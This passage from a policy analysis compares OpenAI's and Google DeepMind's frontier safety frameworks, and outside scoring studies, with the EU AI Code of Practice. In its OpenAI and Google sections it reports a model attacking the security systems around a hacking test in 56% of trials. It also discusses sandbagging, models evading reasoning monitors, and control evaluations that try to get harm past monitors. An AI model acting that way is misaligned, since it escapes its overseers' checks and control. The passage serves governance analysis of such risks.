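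A measurable tier is difficult but possible to write. Suppose a model reaches a hypothetical tier 1 when it changes people's views on a political question as much as a professional campaigner does. A thousand people talk to the campaigner and move 8 points on average on a 100-point scale, and another thousand talk to the model and move 6. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4.2 points in the campaigner's favour to 0.2 points in the model's. The company can't rule out that the model is as persuasive, so a sensible safety margin would put it in tier 1. With 4,000 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from 3.1 to 0.9 points in the campaigner's favour, and the model would stay below the tier. The company would still have to argue that the results of such a test are relevant to elections,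 but it already has to make the same kind of argument about biological benchmarks.

The Model Spec can't fill the gap, because a rule about behaviour is a mitigation under the Code, and a company needs the tier to know how strong that mitigation has to be. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and the revised text covers helping users to make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. That might make a model less manipulative towards its users, but OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully reflect the new text.

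### Loss of control

Version 2 has no category called loss of control. OpenAI split its earlier category of model autonomy into three parts and tracks only one of them, AI self-improvement. The other two, the ability to act for long periods without human direction and the ability to replicate and resist shutdown, are Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) and undermining safeguards, which includes deceiving the people or models that supervise the model, are also Research Categories.

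*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is true of the thresholds, although OpenAI also lists a report on such safeguards as a potential response whenever a model is High in any category. A report is a weaker requirement than a safeguard. At the High level of self-improvement, when AI is doing much of the research, the table requires only better security, which mainly protects the model from theft.

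The Critical level for self-improvement is also high. One of its two indicators is met if OpenAI produces a model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Anthropic's comparable threshold is a doubling of the pace. The companies measure progress differently, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but OpenAI's research could probably speed up a great deal before this indicator triggered a halt.

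The Frontier Governance Framework is closer to the Code. A tier 2 model is roughly as good as an expert at complex, sustained work and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't reliably determine whether it is evading control. OpenAI still calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

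The tiers have two weaknesses as acceptance criteria. Tier 2 combines skill with stealth, so it is unclear where a highly capable model belongs if it breaks rules without hiding it. Tier 3 has a more serious problem, because a model that hides perfectly gives the same test results as one with nothing to hide. OpenAI could get round this by measuring how well its monitors work. An appendix to version 2 suggests having testers train a deliberately hostile agent, or pretend to be one, and checking how much of the harm the monitors catch. A tier might then begin when the monitors miss more than, say, one planted attack in twenty.

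OpenAI has since published a test that would also suit a tier. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The post doesn't give the number of tests, which matters a lot for interpreting a result of zero. No attempts in 50 tests would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%, while none in 1,000 would be consistent with a rate of less than 0.4%.

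The summary's scope is also too narrow. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, when the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. Measure 1.1 covers every model the company is developing or using, and a model in training can escape control before it is released.

### OpenAI's account of July 2026

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, its account of how it meets the EU's requirements. OpenAI says that it contributed to the Code and endorsed it, that it has tested models before release for years, and that its two frameworks together turn principles into practical decisions. The main example is cybersecurity, where OpenAI gives vetted defenders access to its cyber models through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and has worked since May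 with EU and national agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

The example shows a real mitigation, restricting a dangerous capability to people with a legitimate use for it, but OpenAI doesn't connect it to a tier or to any measure in the Code. The account doesn't cover harmful manipulation, loss of control, timeline estimates, the intrusion into Hugging Face earlier that month, or whether the AI Office has objected to the Framework. OpenAI claims that its practices "align" with the Code, which is weaker than claiming to fulfil each commitment, and the text offers little evidence that it fulfils them all.

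### The promised rewrite

Less than three weeks later, on 18 August, OpenAI promised to change the Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, and that it would "evolve" the text to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. It planned to involve outside organisations but gave no date. Press reports, including Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), called this a rewrite. OpenAI maintained that the new measures weren't solely a response to the intrusion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

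Some of the practices had already changed. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every training run in which a model could use tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds something concerning. If it looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The mitigations entry in a Framework should contain these details, but OpenAI has put them in a blog post.

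OpenAI also seems to have missed a commitment in Version 2. In April 2025 it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra, but it let work that met its new security controls continue. On 1 September it declared the model Critical and its safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later. The April 2025 text remained in force throughout. OpenAI can argue that the rule to halt development no longer applied because its August and September posts specified the necessary safeguards. But the Preparedness Framework itself still required a halt and set no standard for resuming development.

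Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers and monitoring to stop the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. It hasn't published a jailbreak success rate at which it would judge these combined safeguards inadequate.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by late November. Its most recent account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), describes the safeguards at each stage, including sandboxes during research, alignment tests before internal use, and protection against misuse after release. It explains the new practice but doesn't seem to replace the old thresholds and decision rules.

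OpenAI doesn't link the rewrite to the Code either. The August post mentions neither the Code nor the AI Office, and OpenAI can revise a voluntary policy when it likes. But the Frontier Governance Framework shares the Preparedness Framework's main thresholds and relies on its rules on who decides, so changing those thresholds or rules would probably require a change to the Frontier Governance Framework too. Some changes to that Framework can't wait for the rewrite. Measure 1.3 requires it to be up to date, and since May OpenAI has added a new monitoring system and a model in its highest cyber tier. If OpenAI amended the Framework in September to reflect them, it should have published a changelog by the end of October under its own 30-day promise. None seems to have appeared, so either OpenAI hasn't made the changes, it doesn't consider them material, or it has sent them only to the AI Office.

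## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework compared with the Code

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document for regulators, while Google seems to have kept one public policy and revised it after the Code appeared. On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind lists version 1.0 (May 2024), version 2.0 (4 February 2025), version 3.0 (22 September 2025) and version 3.1 (17 April 2026). Version 2.0 was in force when the Commission published the Code, and version 3.1 was still the latest at the end of July 2026.

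### Critical levels and early warnings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* centers on Critical Capability Levels, the abilities at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a level, Google traces the main ways a model could lead to such harm and identifies the minimum abilities each would require. In version 2.0 (2025), for example, a model reached one of the two cyber levels if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold compared with the AI tools of 2024.

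Google tries to detect when a model is approaching a critical capability level. It runs early-warning evaluations, which test for the specific threats behind each level, and sets an alert threshold somewhat below the level. The gap is a safety buffer, meant to be wide enough that no model can cross it between rounds of tests.

The faster models improve, the wider the buffer has to be. Suppose a critical level begins at hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the company tests every six months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows about 1.7-fold between tests, so the alert threshold should be about 24 hours. If it doubles every five months, it grows about 2.3-fold, and the threshold should be about 17 hours. Google says it may test more often or move its thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small. The policy does not include a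 fixed testing interval or the thresholds.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold without reaching the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

The buffer guards only against progress between tests, so it is narrower than the safety margin in Measure 4.1, which also applies to the decision to proceed. Under Google's rule, a model is acceptable for development and release if the assessment indicates that it hasn't reached a level, so a model just below that level could pass even if the result were very uncertain. Google reduces this problem by giving models extra tools and computing power in its tests, but it doesn't treat an uncertain result as if the model had reached the level.

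### Security levels and safeguards

For each critical level, Google recommends a RAND security level for protecting the model's weights. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, stressed the change to stronger security. That version recommended level 2 for weapons and cyber, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that automate it.

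Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised the misuse levels to "2+", Google's own security standard. It adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, through measures such as background checks and round-the-clock threat hunting. This brings Google closer to Measure 6.1 of the Code, which requires a company to define the attackers it protects against, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Google argues that the benefits of even higher security for cyber-capable models probably don't justify the harm to innovation, partly because defenders will use AI too.

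For the safeguards on a released model, Google follows a process:

1. It develops protections such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks, tests them, and argues in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. A governance body reviews the case before release.
3. Google updates the case and the protections if monitoring after release turns up new information.

Version 2.0 required the review only before a general public release. Version 3.0 extended it to every release outside the company. In version 3.1, Google may skip the capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if the governance body accepts the risk.

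The process is nearly the same at every level, and version 3.1 adds that Google may wait until a model has reached a level to choose the specific mitigations. Point 2(b) of Measure 1.1 requires an outline of the mitigations in advance. Google's security recommendations meet that requirement fairly well, but its general list of safeguards doesn't, because a reader can't tell how the safeguards would differ from one level to another.

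### Three versions against Measure 1.1

"Missing" again means missing from the public text.

| Item in Measure 1.1 | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger points | Partial: "regularly" | Partial: after training runs, for example | Partial: typically after post-training runs |
| Tiers for CBRN | One | One | Two |
| Tiers for cyber offence | Two | One | One |
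| Tiers for loss of control | Partial: two exploratory, two for AI research | Partial: two "illustrative", two for AI research | Present: one for stealth, two for AI research |
| Tiers for harmful manipulation | Missing | One, exploratory | One, exploratory |
| Mitigations per tier | Partial: security level and general process | Partial: the same | Partial: the same |
| Timeline estimates | Missing | Missing | Missing |
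| Outside influence on decisions | Partial: experts "as needed" | Partial: may involve governments | Partial: the same |
| Allocation of responsibility | Partial: names three councils | Missing | Partial: says that an allocation exists |
| Update process | Partial: periodic review | Present | Present, but the changelog lacks reasons |

Google's tiers became harder to measure soon after the Code began to require measurable ones. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced the criterion of a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks with "sufficient uplift" that leads to extra expected harm "at severe scale". The old research level gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example, while the new one mentions only substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

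*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the new definitions as sharper because they single out the threats that need the strictest treatment. That is a clearer purpose, but the definitions are harder to test against, because expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well the victims would defend themselves, whereas a tester can estimate the cost of an attack with and without a model. Version 3.0 did make one helpful change, which was to compare every misuse level with a world without generative AI, so that new releases can't shift the baseline.

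Google's framework has only one cyber level, so Google will need another as soon as a model reaches it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's alert was a good reason to start writing the second level.

**Timeline estimates.** Google has never published one, although it can hardly place an alert threshold without estimating how fast its models will improve.

**Outside influence.** In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google writes that it "may engage" outside actors, including governments, to inform its development and release practices. This leaves open the question in point 2(d) of whether outsiders have influence, and Google does not describe the process.

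The Framework's public account of who is responsible for what got worse in version 3.0 and partly recovered in version 3.1. In version 2.0, Google named three bodies that might approve a response plan: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also reviewed how staff applied the policy. Version 3.0 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 adds a three-sentence governance section, in which Google says that it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization".

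Commitment 8 of the Code, as reproduced in Zacherl's unofficial online copy, *Code of Practice* (2025), uses almost the same phrase. But point 3 requires a description of how responsibility is allocated, and Google says only that it is allocated. A GovAI staff member similarly complains in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that readers can't find out who decides what, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

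Google does better on updates. It promises to review at least once a year whether the policy is adequate and whether staff have followed it, and to do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds for doubt. Its changelog for version 3.1 lists the changes but not the reasons for them, which Measure 1.3 also requires.

### The capability level for harmful manipulation

Google introduced a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. A model reaches it when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of its conversations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google recommended security level 2, later 2+, because such harm would develop more slowly than a biological attack and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

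Google calls the level exploratory, but unlike its misalignment levels at the time, it came with acceptance rules. A model that reaches it needs a safety case before release. That puts Google ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI on this item, at least publicly. To make the definition a measurable tier, Google would still have to specify which settings count, how large a change in belief is substantial, and how it infers severe-scale harm from a shift measured in a test.

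### Misalignment and use inside the company

The framework's treatment of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, changed twice. Version 2.0 had two exploratory levels. At the first, a model understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it would undermine human control. Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning, which it called an effective mitigation. At the second level the monitor is no longer enough, and Google had no remedy yet. Google also expected developers to check the monitor through control evaluations, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour past it.

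Version 3.0 expanded only part of this work, although Flynn and colleagues describe it as an expansion. Google called the two levels "illustrative only", attached no acceptance rules to them, reduced the monitor to one possible mitigation and dropped the passage on control evaluations. It expanded the treatment of models that can accelerate or automate AI research. Google began to require a safety case before it used such a model on a large scale inside the company, because the model would probably become part of how Google builds AI and might act without direction.

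In version 3.1, Google turned the first misalignment level into a Tracked Capability Level, a new, lower threshold for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google will periodically assess the risks of a model that reaches it, including the risks of internal use, and will add safeguards if the risk is otherwise unacceptable. These commitments are firmer than anything in the earlier versions. However, Google removed the second level, so no threshold now marks the point at which monitoring stops working. It is also odd to class a model that might significantly undermine human control as a less than severe risk.

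Google also replaced "large scale" internal deployment with "high-risk" internal deployment, meaning use by staff for purposes such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. The old wording would cover 30,000 employees drafting emails with a model, while the new wording would cover a team of 12 letting it rewrite the software that guards the weights, which is probably more dangerous. A hacking test like the one OpenAI's models escaped from in July 2026 doesn't clearly fit either description.

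Versions 3.0 and 3.1 require adequate security for further development but no other safeguards, whatever capability level a model has reached. Version 2.0 allowed for pausing development until Google had adequate mitigations, but the later versions don't mention this. Under the Code's Measure 4.2, good protection against theft wouldn't be enough for a model that might evade control during training.

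### Google's reasons for the changes

Google doesn't attribute any of these changes to the Code, and it doesn't mention the Code in the announcement or the later versions. Flynn and colleagues say that the manipulation level builds on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. They credit the update as a whole to work with outside experts, lessons from applying earlier versions and evolving best practice.

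The wording of version 3.0 suggests that the Code mattered too, and Google almost certainly had it at hand when writing. Google considers the chance of safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", the same three words in the same order as Measure 4.1. Version 3.0 also refers once to managing "systemic risk", the AI Act's term, which Google replaced in version 3.1. Flynn and colleagues worry about models that interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, and the Code defines loss of control in the same way.

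Google left manipulation out in February and included it in September, after the Code had made it compulsory for Signatories. This timing suggests that the Code may have influenced the manipulation level but doesn't prove it, and the research Google cites may well have made the level possible. The Code is a weaker explanation for the misalignment changes in version 3.0, because it requires tiers for loss of control with acceptance criteria, and Google declined to attach any until the following April.

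### Recommendations and commitments

In version 2.0, Google described some of its mitigations as recommendations for the industry and warned that it might follow them itself only if other developers did something similar. Google removed that condition in version 3.0, although it still emphasises that the whole field must adopt level 4 security.

The acceptance rules also became firmer. In version 3.0, a model at a critical level was acceptable "if, for example," Google had reduced the risk and secured the weights. Version 3.1 drops "for example", which makes these the actual conditions. They remain easy to satisfy, because Google can accept less than the recommended security if it judges the existing level adequate, if rivals with similar models do no better, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Under Measure 4.1, a company can't weigh benefits against an unacceptable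 risk, and the AI Office wants comparisons with rivals only in exceptional circumstances.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* uses "will" where Google's framework often uses "aim", "intend" or "may". In version 2.0, for instance, Google wrote, "We intend to evaluate our most powerful frontier models regularly". Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, Signatories "will conduct" a full assessment at least before each model goes on the market. Skipping a test would therefore break a commitment under the Code, but would only be a change of plans under Google's framework.

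The difference is larger for disclosure. Google writes that if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". Signatories to the Code "will report their implemented measures and processes to the AI Office", and they must do so for every model with systemic risk, including the ones they consider safe. Google only states an aim, so it can fall short without breaching anything, and it alone judges whether a model meets the conditions for sharing.

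### Which document the AI Office received

Neither Google nor the Commission appears to have said which document Google submitted as its Framework, but the Frontier Safety Framework is the most likely basis. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google doesn't seem to have introduced a separate compliance framework, welcomes this, and treats the policy as a guide to how Google meets some of its regulatory obligations. The review also notes that version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". The change would suit a document for regulators, who deal with the company that sells the models.

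Google's public text has no timeline estimates and no real account of who is responsible, so it can't be the whole of an adequate Framework. Either Google gave the AI Office a longer version, or its Framework falls short of Measure 1.1. The first seems more likely, since the public text borrows phrases from Measure 4.1 and Google is unlikely to have overlooked point 2(c). But Google, unlike OpenAI, doesn't label its public text a summary of its EU Framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the gaps are in the Framework or only in the published version. If Google confirmed version 3.1 as its Framework on the day of publication, the AI Office should have had the full text by 24 April 2026.

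## What outside studies found in company frameworks

Several research groups have compared the published policies of a dozen or so companies and found that almost all had gaps similar to those in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But outsiders can study only what companies publish, and the Frameworks that Signatories send to the AI Office are confidential.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which predates the Code, proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F, so that governments, academics and civil society could judge company policies. It included only sample grades to illustrate the scheme.

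### Precedents for the Code's measures

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, searched frameworks, model cards and similar documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each of the Code's safety and security measures. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

A measure can have precedent at five companies without being common practice. If every measure had relevant passages from exactly five of 13 companies, the average company would have relevant passages for only 38% of the measures. So CSET could reasonably say that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", even though most of its measures had some precedent. A passage can also be relevant without committing the company to anything, because a statement that a company "may consider" outside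 testing and a promise to do it before every release could both count. Stelling and colleagues stress that their report doesn't indicate legal compliance.

They worked from the third draft of March 2025, which had 16 safety and security commitments. The final text has ten, but its duties aren't necessarily lighter, since Commitment 1 alone covers creating, applying, updating and notifying the Framework. Anyone who uses the quotations today has to match them to the final measures by subject and check that the wording still fits.

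Public documents also can't show what a company does in practice. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on tracing the origin of AI-generated content, for instance by watermarking, and worst on protecting model weights, perhaps partly because they disclose little about their security.

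### Scores for twelve frameworks

The most detailed scoring study is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, they assessed the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit to firm promises than to discretionary wording. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process.

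Seven of the twelve companies have signed the Code's safety chapter:

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
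| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The median for the seven Signatories is also 18%, so on this measure their published policies were no stronger than those of the whole group.

The last row shows the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing provision for every criterion, which is three times the median. The largest gap is in governance, where other industries have long used risk committees, risk officers and internal audit. Because the four groups count equally, raising governance alone from 20% to 75% would add about 14 points to a company's overall score. That would bring a company at the median to about 32%, close to Anthropic and OpenAI. Analysis and evaluation has the lowest ceiling, 39%, because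 no company has a good version to copy yet.

The SaferAI study has three main limits. The researchers scored whether a commitment exists and how firm and specific it is, but not whether it would work, so a company could earn points for a clear threshold that it had set far too high. Scoring involves judgement, although the researchers publish their reasons for all 780 scores. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

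### Counting elements and measuring their depth

METR takes a simpler approach in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), whose latest edition dates from December 2025. It covers the same twelve companies, records whether each policy contains any of nine elements, and quotes relevant passages of the Code beside the company texts. Its results look much better than SaferAI's:

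| Element | Policies that contain it, by METR's count | SaferAI's scores on a related criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | 8 companies score 10% or less on numerical thresholds |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | None scores above 50%; 8 score 25% or less |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 of 12 | 7 score 10% or less on frequency |
| Accountability | 12 of 12 | 7 score zero on internal audit |

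By METR's count, only three companies lack an evaluation schedule, so at least four of the seven that SaferAI scored very low on frequency must have one. The results are compatible because METR records whether a company has written something on the subject, while SaferAI's researchers judge how specific it is. A company that plans to test "regularly" would do well in METR's count and badly in SaferAI's scoring. SaferAI's approach is closer to what matters under the Code, since Measure 1.1 requires a company to describe and justify its trigger points.

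The two groups can also read the same text differently. METR counts Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development, but SaferAI's researchers scored the company no more than 25% on those conditions.

METR's list of the threats each policy covers can be compared with the Code's four specified risks. Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons, and at least ten cover cyberattacks. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA cover manipulation, and NVIDIA hasn't signed the Code.

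Such comparisons go out of date quickly. The December edition uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, up to 3.4. SaferAI's researchers also used version 2.2 when they gave Anthropic 100% for the frequency of its evaluations, but Anthropic has since dropped that schedule.

### Grades from 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July, when the Code's duties had applied for almost a year. The index covers nine companies and draws on public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers from five of them. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. In the safety frameworks area, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese developer Z.ai received a D-,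 and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. None of these last four has published a framework.

The experts chose their own weights for the indicators within each area, so nobody can recalculate a grade as they could a SaferAI score. The Future of Life Institute listed the matching Code measures beside the evidence as background for the experts, not as a marking scheme.

The experts' main worry was that commitments don't last. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases making the pledges depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. That criticism applies less to the EU, where Article 55 already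 applied and enforcement was less than a month away.

### The weakest elements

**Acceptance criteria.** All the studies that examined how companies decide what risk is acceptable found this part of the frameworks underdeveloped. None of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored above 10% for either stating its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity or setting numerical requirements for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that company frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

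xAI shows why this matters. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August removed them. In between, it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft. With the numbers gone, an outsider could no longer hold the company to them.

Companies also rarely collect the most direct evidence for their tiers. Many biological tiers depend on how much a model helps people with little training. A company can measure this by giving some volunteers the model and others only ordinary tools. The Future of Life Institute reports that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model assessed in its index.

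**Independent assurance.** The studies also agree that independent assurance is weak. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer. External review was more common but usually narrow. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The index's experts found that almost no company had its safety evaluations reviewed by anyone truly independent, partly because developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their testers.

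Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for committing to look for risks outside their fixed categories, and the other three scored 10% at most. This is a more direct problem under the Code than the lack of numerical tolerances, because the Code requires Signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies.

The studies contain little about forecasting. METR's nine elements don't include timeline estimates, and forecasting isn't among the main findings of SaferAI's study or the index. METR looks for elements that policies have in common, so it would miss one that hardly any company has. The evidence of weak forecasting comes from the policies themselves, since the latest public frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no dated estimate for reaching the next tier.

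The agreement between the studies is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because they aren't independent of one another. Lily Stelling and Siméon Campos worked on both the mapping of the third draft and SaferAI's scoring, and the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, along with some of the evidence, from SaferAI. But the institute's experts chose their own grades, and METR made its own count. The researchers also read the same public texts, so a gap that several of them report is probably a real gap in what companies have published, though not necessarily in what they do.

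### Why a low score need not mean a breach

The studies often assess a different document from the one the Code governs. SaferAI's researchers scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it more comprehensive than the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, but the latter is more likely to be the basis for Anthropic's EU Framework. According to the index, the March 2026 version of the Frontier Compliance Framework uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and has added harmful manipulation. For OpenAI, the index's comparison of how companies identify risks uses the Preparedness Framework, not the summary of its EU Framework that OpenAI published six days before the evidence cutoff.

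Mistral, the extreme case, received an F because it has published no framework, but it has signed the whole Code. If its models don't count as having systemic risk, it doesn't need a Framework. If they do, the AI Office may hold a complete one that nobody else has seen. Mistral would then probably still have to publish a summary, so the F might indicate a breach of Measure 10.2, but it wouldn't show whether Mistral had met Commitment 1.

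SaferAI's standards also differ from the Code's. SaferAI calls its criteria an aspirational benchmark and says only that they resemble some of the Code's provisions. A company loses points for stating no maximum probability of disaster, but it can satisfy Measure 4.1 with measurable tiers, a safety margin and a justification. A company also loses points for not specifying when it tests its models, and it would fall short of Measure 1.1 if its Framework left this out. The total score combines both kinds of shortfall, so the AI Office would need to look at the individual criteria to tell them apart.

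A high score or a long list of precedents doesn't prove compliance either. Commitment 1 requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework, and Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that company practice alone can't settle what that means. They propose that a wider group of experts establish it through scientific discussion, based on whether a measure is technically feasible, proportionate to its burden and open to independent checks. The AI Office would then make the formal assessment with support from the Scientific Panel.

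A published limit on jailbreak success might pass all three. Developers already measure how often jailbreaks work, stating a limit takes little effort, and outside testers can check it. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on such limits, but under this approach a Signatory couldn't defend leaving one out just by pointing to its competitors. The proposal isn't official guidance, and a company could argue that a fixed limit would be misleading because jailbreaks vary in difficulty. Its case would be stronger if it explained how it decides that its safeguards are good enough without one.

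## Which parts now bind and which stay the provider's choice

Companies must obey Article 55 of the Act whether or not they choose to sign the Code. The Framework matters in law because Signatories use it to show that they comply with Article 55. A low score in an outside study has no legal effect, and a gap between a company's policy and the Code has none by itself.

### Three ways to show compliance

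Under Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act, providers can demonstrate compliance through a harmonised standard, a code of practice or "alternative adequate means".

A harmonised standard would protect a company best, because following one creates a presumption of conformity. The Commission would have to presume that the company complied with its duties, to the extent the standard covered them, until the Commission could show otherwise. No such standard seems to exist yet for these models.

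A provider "may rely" on the Code, but the Code's objectives state that adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. In principle, the Commission could find that a provider had followed every measure and still failed to mitigate a systemic risk. This would be unusual, because Measure 4.1 requires a Signatory to justify how its criteria ensure that risks are acceptable, and a provider that left a serious risk unmitigated would normally have got that justification wrong too.

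The only presumption in the Code concerns Measure 8.1, on the allocation of responsibilities, not compliance with the Act. Martino Lena therefore overstates the Code's effect when she writes that providers sign it to create a presumption of compliance.

Signatories can probably still rely on the Code, even though Article 56 has had no approval step since the July 2026 amendment. Article 55 requires providers "who do not adhere to an approved code of practice" to use other means, and read literally, this would now include Signatories. But an earlier sentence in Article 55 lets providers rely on codes "within the meaning of Article 56" and doesn't mention approval. The Commission also treats its published assessment that the Code is adequate as sufficient.

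### Companies that haven't signed

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have to use the third route for any model with systemic risk that they sell in the EU. The European Commission says such a provider must explain why its means of compliance are adequate, and the Commission then assesses them. Latham & Watkins thinks the AI Office may in practice expect standards comparable to the Code's, although holding non-signatories to the Code would undermine the Code's voluntary nature.

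A non-signatory doesn't have to confirm a Framework by a deadline, send it to the AI Office within five business days or assess it every year. It could also leave out the items with the least basis in Article 55, such as timeline estimates and the statement on outside influence. Leaving out tests, risk criteria and safeguards would be much harder, because Article 55 itself requires providers to evaluate models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a provider can hardly prove that it does this consistently without writing down how.

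That freedom brings uncertainty, because a non-signatory has to guess what will persuade the Commission, while a Signatory knows which measures the Commission will check it against. The Commission has also indicated that it may send non-signatories more requests for information. A Signatory that later left the Code would be in the same position.

### When a company breaks its own Framework

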